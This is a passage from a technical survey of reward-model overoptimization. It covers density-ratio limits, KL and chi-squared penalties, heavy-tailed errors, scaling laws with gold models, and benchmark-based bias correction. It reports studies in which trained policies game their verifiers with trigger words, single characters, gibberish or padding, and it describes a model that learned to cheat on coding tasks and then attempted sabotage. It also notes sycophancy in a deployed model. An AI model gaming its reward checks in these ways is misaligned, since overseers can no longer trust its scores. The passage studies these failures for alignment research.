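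Limiting the density ratio also limits how much the search can gain. If an excellent answer has a one-in-a-million chance under S, a quantilizer with q = 10% has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of returning it. The limit also has to apply to whole answers. If a system chose each word separately from the top half of its options, the density ratio could double with every word, and a 400-word answer could become 2⁴⁰⁰ times as probable as it was under S.

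### When a KL penalty limits the damage

A KL penalty limits the density ratio only if the scores have a limited range. Since the ratio is proportional to exp(U(x)/β), it is at most exp(R/β) if the highest and lowest scores differ by R. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is about 22,000. Halving β squares the bound, to about 485 million.

Even without a limit on the density ratio, a small KL divergence can limit the average error if large errors are rare enough. Let X = U − V be the amount by which the proxy overstates an answer's value. A standard inequality gives, for every t > 0,

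E_T[X] ≤ ( KL(T‖S) + ln E_S[e^(tX)] ) / t

If X is normally distributed under S with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives E_T[X] ≤ σ√(2 · KL). The proxy can then overstate a policy's average value by at most one standard deviation at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and by at most two at 2 nats. Similar limits apply when the error is bounded.

The inequality is useless if the error X is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, because the average of e^(tX) is then infinite for every positive t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that no other argument can restore the guarantee. If the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy exceeds the target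 on average while staying below the limit.

Their construction makes a small group of extreme answers slightly less rare. Suppose the probability that X exceeds t is t⁻³. The policy raises the total probability of answers with errors above t to 10/t and scales down the rest. These answers alone contribute at least 10 to the average error. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) · ln( (10/t) / t⁻³ )

For t = 1,000, the extreme answers make up 1% of all answers and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, they make up one answer in 100,000 and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same shares of extreme answers would give a divergence of about 10 nats for both values of t.

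Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, because the proxy score can be arbitrarily high while the true value is no better than the reference policy's. In this construction, the outcome is less severe than the name suggests. A policy that differs from the reference policy on one answer in 100,000 can't do much worse on average if the true objective is bounded, and its rate of wrong verdicts can't rise much either. But its average score no longer indicates its average value, so developers who watched only the score and the KL divergence would see what looked like a large improvement from a very small change in the policy.

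A quantilizer with a fixed q avoids this, because the average size of its errors is at most 1/q times the average under S, even if the errors are heavy-tailed. The protection disappears as q approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues also study a search that keeps only answers above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining answers returns to its average under S as the threshold rises, because large errors account for almost every score above a very high threshold.

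### Light-tailed errors can still be harmful

Optimization works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Since U = V + X, the weight exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so true values rise just as they would with a perfect reward model. For instance, if V and X are both normal with variance 1 and β = 0.1, the average true value rises by 10 points and the average score by 20. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

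Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones can be insufficient. In one of their examples, the true value has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right when the true value is below −1 or above 1. Between −1 and 1, the proxy has normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But the highest scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because only that group has errors, and they vary more than the true values do. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average true value back to zero.

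Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. When Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the scores were roughly normally distributed, although the result for random sequences of tokens (word fragments) was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. Best-of-n would need more than a million draws to reach the same KL divergence.

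This is reasonable evidence against extreme scores that are easy to reach in those models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light tails also don't explain why optimizing against a reward model often lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between the error and the true value causes this, as in the example with the two groups.

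Developers can rule out heavy-tailed scores by capping them, but this can create a new error. Returns on financial trades are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

The way developers compute the penalty can also weaken it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse the common practice of limiting each answer's log density ratio to a threshold τ, which makes training more stable. This limits the penalty on any answer to βτ, however rare the answer was. Suppose β = 0.1 and τ = 5, so the maximum penalty is 0.5, and suppose ordinary answers score 0.3 while one answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance scores 1. The best policy under the clipped objective gives that answer about 95% of the time. With the full penalty, its probability would be about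 one in a billion.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence gives much more weight than the KL divergence to rare answers that become common. When both are written as averages over T, an answer that has become 1,000 times as probable contributes 999 to the chi-squared average and 6.9 to the KL average. In the heavy-tailed construction with t = 1,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, but the KL divergence is 0.15 nats.

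It also limits the error in a reward model's average score. For scores and true values between 0 and 1, Tang and colleagues prove that

| J_U(π) − J_V(π) | ≤ √(1 + χ²(T‖S)) · √( E_S[(U − V)²] )

The first factor is the amplification caused by the shift, and the second is the root-mean-square error on the data used to train the reward model. For best-of-n without ties, 1 + χ² is exactly n²/(2n − 1), so the amplification grows roughly as √(n/2). With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the average score is within 0.14 of the average true value for best-of-16 and within 0.35 for best-of-100. To guarantee a difference below 0.1, the developer can use at most 7 draws.

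To use this bound, a developer also needs the root-mean-square error, which Tang and colleagues note is typically not observable when people only compare pairs of answers. Because the bound covers questions as well as answers, the developer needs some account of how the questions change too. The overall amplification is at most the amplification from new questions multiplied by the largest amplification from new answers to any one question. If new questions contribute a factor of 2, the limit for best-of-16 doubles to 0.29.

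Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation between the proxy and the true objective instead of the size of the error. Let ρ be this correlation over S, which must be positive, and let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of the two scores. For any policy π that stays within the support of the reference policy π₀,

(J_V(π) − J_V(π₀)) / σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (J_U(π) − J_U(π₀)) / σ_U − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²(T‖S)) ]

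To prove this, one can split U into a part proportional to V and a remainder uncorrelated with V under S. The shift can raise the remainder's average by at most the square-root term, so any further rise in the proxy score must come from V.

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and scores under S are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.53 standard deviations, and the square-root term is 1.17, so the true value rises by at least 0.39 standard deviations. The guaranteed rise is largest at 6 draws, at 0.64 standard deviations, and disappears after 28 draws. If ρ is 0.5, it disappears after only 4. The true value may keep rising beyond these points, but the correlation on past data no longer guarantees it.

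In longer tasks, which distributions are compared can matter more than which divergence is used. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a system that gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy would. Each action looks similar to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalize the divergence between the two policies' distributions of states and actions over the whole task. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, this is the same as comparing the distributions of answers.

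In the glucose task, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty gave −599 thousand, and adding a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand. Penalizing the states and actions reached gave −48.9 thousand with KL and −47.6 thousand with chi-squared. In the language-model task, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, the reference policy scored 16.37, the KL penalty 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. In a pandemic simulation, KL did better than chi-squared when both penalties applied to the states reached. For each penalty, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best of several strengths, so developers without access to it would have to choose another way.

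*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and shows that this caps the density ratio at about 1 + R/β, instead of exp(R/β). The table below compares the main methods for an evaluator that wrongly gives 2% of the answers to each question a score of 1 and gives all the others a score of 0.

| Search | Limit on the density ratio | Target error |
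|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 18% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 87% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 10 | 20% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.8% |
| Chi-squared and KL penalties, β = 0.1 | 11 | 17% |

The stricter penalty also limits good answers. Suppose an excellent answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance under S and scores 1, while all others score 0. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty allows the policy to give this answer 96% of the time, but the combined penalty allows at most 1.1%. Accordingly, Huang and colleagues' guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that the past data cover well, and the number of preference labels required grows in proportion to 1 + χ² for the comparison policy. The guarantee also assumes that the model class can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty.

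Huang and colleagues tested the idea by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. On a summarization task at a standard setting, the new method had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO had 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. With a penalty parameter ten times smaller and four passes through the data, the new method won 51.6% of comparisons and DPO won 0.5%. Huang and colleagues call these evaluations preliminary, and the same parameter value imposes a stronger penalty in the new method than in DPO. The results still suggest that the new method is less sensitive to a penalty set too low.

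### Stopping early

Developers can also stop a search before the true value starts to fall, if they know how far the proxy might be from the true objective. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a rule for doing this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for tasks with a finite number of states and actions. They represent a policy as a vector of how often it takes each action in each state, and a reward function as a vector of the values it gives to those state-action pairs. The policy's average reward is the dot product of the two vectors.

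A change of policy is a step in some direction. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, after removing differences that no policy can affect. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, it could make an angle as large as φ + θ with the true reward. If that angle exceeds 90 degrees, the step might reduce the true value. The search should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible rate. That threshold is 17% of the largest rate when θ is 10 degrees and 71% when θ is 45 degrees.

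The proxy rises more slowly as optimization continues because the search runs into limits on what a policy can do. At first, the search can move in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. Later, some actions already have probability zero, so the search has to move along the boundary of the possible policies, where the true reward may fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grids, trees and random decision tasks. Without it, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it sacrificed between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If developers choose too small a θ, the rule may give no protection.

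Some readers of the paper objected that Goodhart's law is mainly about failures of generalization, not approximation. If the proxy U is within e of the true value V on every input, the input with the highest proxy score is at most 2e worse than the best one. But in the usual examples, the proxy isn't even roughly right in the situation that optimization creates. For example, if a government pays for dead snakes, people may start breeding them, and the number of dead snakes is then no longer a reasonable measure of progress.

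This objection doesn't affect the proof, since a small enough θ would rule out such cases. But we can't determine θ from a held-out test. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally common answers, the proxy reversed the values of ten answers, but its average error was only 0.01. After we subtract the average score, only those ten answers have nonzero scores. The proxy and the true objective are then exactly opposite, so θ is 180 degrees.

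The correlation on S would reveal the problem in that example because S gives every answer the same probability, but in general it wouldn't, because the angle θ gives equal weight to every possible state-action pair, however rare it is under S. A language model's past answers come from a tiny part of the space of possible texts, so θ depends almost entirely on texts that no validation set contains. Developers need some other reason to believe that the proxy is accurate on those texts.

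### Repeated selection

Each round of selection multiplies the limit on the density ratio. If a developer draws ten sets of ten answers, keeps the best of each set, and then keeps the best of the ten winners, the result is the best of 100 answers. The limit on the density ratio is then 100, and the worst-case error rises from 18% to 87%. In general, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single selection from n^k answers. Scoring the same ten answers again doesn't raise the limit, because it adds no new draws.

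Developers can compound selection without drawing many more answers by training the policy on the winners. Aminian and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2 used best-of-n outputs for further training. If a policy learned to reproduce its best-of-10 winners exactly, the next round could draw ten answers from the improved policy instead of 100 from the original one. Each round would add only ten draws but multiply the largest density ratio by ten, so the ratio would reach 100,000 after five rounds. If one in 100,000 of the original policy's answers had an undeserved top score, the fifth round would return such an answer 63% of the time, although a held-out test of 10,000 cases would have had a 90% chance of containing none.

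The shift allowed by a KL penalty compounds in the same way if developers reset the reference policy to the latest policy after each round. The exponential weights multiply, so k rounds with strength β have the same result as one round with strength β/k. For scores between 0 and 1, one round with β = 1 limits the density ratio to about 2.7, but ten rounds allow a ratio of up to about 22,000. Each round's penalty measures only the distance from the previous policy, so the total shift can be large even when each step is small. Developers have to compare the latest policy with the one that produced the validation data to know whether the original validation still applies.

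Selection alone stays within the support of S because it can return only answers that S could have produced. Evolutionary searches also mutate the winners, which removes this limit. In the earlier answer-length example, S produces answers of at most 200 words, and the true value peaks at 500. If each round lengthens the best answer by 10%, the first mutation leaves the support. The true value rises for about ten rounds, from 1.6 to 2.5, then falls to about zero by the seventeenth. The proxy score rises throughout, and we can't tell from the past data which mutations help and which harm.

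### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search rewards candidates for being different from what it has already found, and doesn't use the proxy. It describes each candidate by its behaviour, such as where a simulated robot ends up in a maze. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. The search mutates the most novel candidates and adds some of them to the archive, which lowers the novelty of similar candidates found later.

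A single best-of-n selection limits the density ratio to n, even when novelty is the score. That limit disappears when mutation and the archive keep moving the search to new places. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of behaviour, and S gives the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. An evaluator that is right about the first ten kinds and wrong about the rest has a source error of about 0.1%. If the search has spread its discoveries evenly over the first 20 kinds, the error is 50% and the largest density ratio is about 52,000. After 100 kinds, the error is 90%, and the ratio grows without limit as the search continues.

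Unlike a search that maximizes U, novelty search has no built-in tendency to find answers that U overrates, but that tendency returns if developers later use U to choose the best discoveries. Assuming the error is Lipschitz helps only near the validated inputs, because the possible error grows with distance from them. If the archive starts with those inputs, novelty search rewards candidates for increasing that distance.

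The validation still covers discoveries that resemble past data closely enough. Suppose 40% of the discoveries fall in regions where the density ratio is at most 3, and the evaluator's error rate on past data is 2%. Wrong verdicts in those regions can make up at most 6% of all discoveries, so the evaluator is wrong about at most 15% of the discoveries there, but it could be wrong about all of the remaining 60%.

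## Do reward models lose accuracy as the policy they train moves away?

The density ratio bounds the harm a search could do for a given source error, but the actual harm depends on where a real reward model's errors lie. Measuring that harm requires knowing the true value of the answers the policy produces during optimization, and having people label so many answers is expensive.

### Experiments with a gold model

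In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human raters. They defined an answer's true value as its score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held out a tenth of them, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

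The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set that policy's average gold score to 0. The gold scores closely followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For a given α, a larger β makes the peak earlier and lower. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

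Larger proxies had a smaller β. If α stays the same, halving β in the best-of-n formula doubles the highest gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

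If the proxy's error were only independent normal noise, the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy score, as in the earlier example, at the rate Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise)). Such noise can't explain why the gold score fell, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. Under best-of-n, however, every candidate comes from the fixed initial policy, so that policy could produce the answers that caused the fall, though they must have been rare under it.

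### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score across all values of n.

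This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that pattern continued, M would have to rise from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion to produce the same gain as a rise from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on ln M fitted almost as well, and by that formula 150 million comparisons would be enough. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, but both imply rapidly diminishing returns from extra labels.

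Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain. Suppose the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. Then no method that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The comparisons include at most 2M different answers. For any other answer, the best estimate is the overall average, so choosing it brings no expected gain. The highest of m independent normal values exceeds their average by at most about σ√(2 ln m), which is where the logarithm of M comes from. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, that logarithm is about 6.4 nats, and the labels can't support any further gain from a KL divergence above that. Independence is a strong assumption, since reward models are useful because similar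 answers tend to have similar values. The parameter p accounts for this similarity only crudely.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the earlier reinforcement-learning curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. The curve fits well, but so does a quadratic in d, so the good fit is weak evidence for any particular cause.

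### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

All of these experiments track average scores. The covariate-shift explanation predicts, more specifically, that the same reward model ranks pairs of answers from the optimized policy less accurately than pairs from the reference policy. Few studies report both accuracies.

Ackermann and colleagues measured this in a small artificial task, where the policy picks a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks. Their reward model, a neural network with four hidden units, ranked pairs of points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy on the current policy's points fell quickly as the policy moved. The policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the model on the original labels, reweighted toward the current policy, made it accurate there again. The true reward function and the labels had not changed, so this is a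 clear case of covariate shift combined with a model too simple to be accurate everywhere.

For language models, the same paper reports only how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. On a summarization task, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. When the researchers kept the old reward model and only moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, the policy won 67.5%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from letting the policy move further under the old reward model, rather than from a more accurate one. These were single training runs, but they suggest that the old reward model was still useful at that distance.

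In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors made by verifiers, which are programs or models that check whether an answer is correct. They found that almost all the published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. In one exception, a verifier that works without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. This drop might have nothing to do with optimization against the verifier, since a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. In another exception, a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning, became less accurate as reinforcement learning continued. Gupta and Joshi conclude that fixed tests may understate how often a policy finds answers that a verifier wrongly accepts, but that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

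The term "on-policy accuracy" can also be misleading. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports accuracy both on a standard preference dataset and on the policy's outputs, but those outputs come from the policy before optimization. Comparing the two can reveal a mismatch that existed before optimization, but not one that optimization caused.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

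Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers show why a single error rate isn't enough to predict what happens in training. If a verifier randomly accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of correct ones, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. The policy still learns to prefer correct answers, but more slowly. In general, random errors multiply the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate of wrong acceptance and ρ⁻ the rate of wrong rejection.

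Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared to 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

An error tied to something the policy can control is much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, built a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a verifier that accepted any answer starting with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger improved the reward and how often the policy initially used it. The verifiers' rules stayed fixed, so their overall error rates rose only because the policy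 produced the trigger more often, as in the density-ratio formula.

Similar errors occur in verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. Li and colleagues trained policies against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics questions, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

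A verifier that does well on a fixed test can still be exploited by the policy it trains. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares a specially trained verifier with the model it started from and with a rule-based checker. The trained verifier scored well on fixed answers, but during reinforcement learning the policy learned to satisfy it with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The verifier's reward diverged from the true reward, and training eventually collapsed. Training remained stable with the other two verifiers, so in this case extra training on the verification task made the verifier less reliable under optimization.

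Whether a reward model scores too high or too low also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an exact verifier scored every output while the policy trained against degraded ones. The policy began at 0.731 on new test cases. After 150 steps with the exact reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905. With one degraded verifier that scored answers well below their true value, the policy still reached 0.875. When verifiers were too generous, policies exploited them by padding their answers. This agrees with the earlier argument that a search increases the weight of overestimates and reduces the weight of underestimates.

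### Shifts that no search produced

More studies have tested reward models on new data than on the outputs of policies optimized against them. An early study using new data, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), tested a reward model that was accurate on 72.3% of pairs of English summaries by translating the texts into French, Spanish and German. Average accuracy fell to 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, 65.7% when only the responses were, and 64.4% when both were. Guessing would give 50%, so translating only the responses removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance.

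LeVine and colleagues also garbled the texts by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When they changed the responses slightly, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so a developer who relied on its confidence would have had little warning. When they changed the responses heavily, confidence fell too. They note that the original labels may no longer fit heavily garbled responses, and they don't claim that random word changes resemble any real shift.

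The size of a shift is a poor guide to how much accuracy a reward model loses. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes 69 shifts, some of them extreme and others designed to expose a particular mistake. Reward models did remarkably well on the extreme shifts but often failed on the targeted ones, for example when a prompt offered the model $100 for a wrong answer. One reason is that the reward models tended to prefer text to which a language model assigns high probability. This preference favored good answers in many unfamiliar domains, but it led to errors on tests designed so that the more probable text was not the better answer. Optimizing against a proxy is more like the targeted tests, because it moves the policy toward whatever the proxy overrates.

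In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a small reward model, the teacher, to label pairs of answers, then trained a larger one, the student, on those weak labels. They trained each student on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested it on the others of the same kind. With the plain method, students scored on average 1.0 points below a strongly supervised ceiling on their own dataset, but 6.4 points below it on the others.

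Weak labels caused only 1.15 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 points remained even with gold labels from the source dataset, so better labels for the same answers would not have removed most of the gap. The paper proposes keeping the student's internal representations close to the pretrained model's. This usually helped, but one student trained this way beat its teacher by 0.3 points on its own dataset and fell 2.6 points behind on another.

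Le and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in annotation rules and preferences as well as in prompts and answers. Raters for two datasets might judge the same pair differently. Some of the 5.2 points may therefore reflect a change in the true objective, which stays fixed under covariate shift.

A similar problem appears in policies. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat in coding tasks and then became more broadly misaligned, to the point of attempting sabotage. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it acts on its own over many steps. This is evidence that a good result on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. However, the shift from chat to agentic tasks came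 from the researchers' choice of tests, not from optimization against a proxy, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a reward model loses accuracy under optimization.

### Cases where accuracy carries over

An image classifier's accuracy on old data is often a good guide to its accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted versions of tasks such as recognizing objects, satellite images and wildlife. Accuracy on the familiar version was strongly correlated with accuracy on the shifted one across architectures, training set sizes and training times, and the relationship was more precise than domain adaptation theory would suggest. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for classifying tissue samples.

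This finding concerns how models rank, not how accurate they are. If every model lost 20 points on the new data, old and new accuracy would correlate perfectly, but the old results would overstate the new ones by 20 points. These tests also gave all the models the same new inputs, whereas a search gives each reward model the answers it overrates.

Even so, better reward models often withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons gave similar gold scores under best-of-n, whether they reached that error through more parameters or more data. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clearer example, in which language models judged answers against a list of criteria. On a fixed set of medical and science answers, the weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and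 the stronger one 92%. On an independent health benchmark, the policy trained against the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against the stronger judge improved until the end of training.

That study also comes close to measuring the judges' accuracy on the cases that matter most here, the criteria that a policy has just learned to satisfy according to its judge. The researchers count how many of these the reference panel rejects. A test on ordinary answers would mix these new successes with old ones that are easier to judge.

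*Calibrated Decision Rewards* provides the strongest evidence against a general loss of accuracy. In its run, described earlier, the average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy. Over all 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the judge's scores had an AUROC of 0.956, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time. The developers had calibrated the judge on other data, and it remained well calibrated on these answers.

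The run lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too few for the policy to find an exploit. With the weaker judge of medical answers, the decline began after step 200. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the collapse into empty answers took up to about 170 steps. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the reward from a logic checker began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, so this comparison is only rough.

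### Distribution shift or a flawed metric?

Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimization as a distribution shift. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the problem to a metric that "was never quite right" rather than to a failure to generalize. For example, raters may prefer supportive, confident answers to accurate ones. A reward model that predicts these raters perfectly would still train a policy to flatter its users. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic.

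The two views partly concern different errors. Gao and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their experiment contains only the first mismatch, because they define the true objective as the gold model's scores. It shows that this mismatch alone can make true quality rise and then fall, but not how much of the problem in real systems comes from the labels.

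In an experiment Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's. This is hard to explain by flawed labels alone, because both models learned from the same kind of labels and any bias in them should have raised both scores. The gap suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model.

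To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to measure two error rates separately on answers from the reference policy (S) and the optimized policy (T). The first is how often the reward model disagrees with new verdicts from the same kind of raters. The second is how often those raters disagree with a careful check of what users want, such as an unhurried expert review.

| Explanation | Reward model against raters | Raters against careful check |
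|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | low on S, high on T | low on both |
| Metric flawed throughout | low on both | high on both |
| Rare rater errors that the search magnifies | low on both | low on S, high on T |

The last row combines the two views, because the metric is flawed from the start but the harm still comes from the shift. If raters are wrong about only 2% of ordinary answers, a perfect copy of their judgement has a 2% error rate on S, and a search can increase that rate as it can any other.

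Researchers have to choose the pairs for this comparison carefully, because optimized answers to the same question are often more alike than ordinary ones, and close pairs are harder for any judge to rank. Accuracy could therefore drop even if the reward model were equally reliable on both distributions. To control for this, researchers can compare only pairs with similar differences in true value. They can also train a second reward model of the same kind on labels from T. If it does much better on T than the old one, the pairs weren't too hard, and the old model lacked the right data.

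Retraining also tests the shift explanation indirectly. If the shift causes the problem, updating the reward model for the current policy's answers should help, whereas new labels with the same bias would not fix a flawed metric. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that continually adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses led to faster training and higher true reward than leaving it fixed. This supports the shift explanation for the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. But the bias Lambert describes is in the labels, and detecting it requires a standard other than the raters' judgments.

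## Can a better benchmark on the same data reveal the failure?

Developers check a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs. If they find a bias, such as a preference for long answers, they can correct it and run the benchmark again to see whether the model has improved. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed on the benchmark is enough to establish that the correction will help, even if developers know the true value of every answer in it. The outcome also depends on the policy they go on to optimize, and the benchmark may contain no information about that policy.

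### Removing one bias

A typical correction starts with a regression. Developers describe each benchmark answer by a few measurable features, such as its length, how confident it sounds and how much it agrees with the user. They find the weighted sum of these features that best fits the reward model's scores. The weight on length estimates how much the reward model relies on it, so for each answer they subtract this weight times the answer's length from its score. If they repeat the regression on the same benchmark, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are the same as before.

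This follows from the algebra, so a benchmark test for the targeted bias passes whether or not the correction helps. Optimization can still go wrong because features tend to occur together. For example, if long answers usually contain more hedging, a policy that stops writing long answers may also stop hedging.

Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, one optimized against the original reward model and one against the corrected model, with the same KL penalty. They look at the change in average true value and at the changes in other biases, meaning features that contribute nothing to the true value. The correction is

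- a success if the true value rises and the other biases stay the same;
- a contaminated success if the true value rises but another bias changes;
- a bias substitution if another bias changes and the true value doesn't rise;
- an overcorrection if the true value falls and the other biases stay the same.

It is also possible that neither the true value nor the other biases change.

### Four policies with the same benchmark results

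Theorem 3.9 states that, for any KL penalty strength, there are four reference policies that lead to these four outcomes. The true objective, the reward model, the correction and everything on the benchmark are the same in all four cases.

The proof uses answers with three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy, each measured as a deviation from its average. The true objective V is accuracy alone, and the reward model U is the sum of all three. On the benchmark, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so the regression gives each a weight of 1. The corrected reward model is therefore confidence plus accuracy.

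Each reference policy also produces features with mean 0 and variance 1, but length may be correlated with the other two. Optimization raises each feature's average by that feature's weight plus each other feature's weight times the correlation between the two, all divided by the penalty strength β. With β = 1, the correction changes average accuracy from 1 plus the correlation between length and accuracy to 1.

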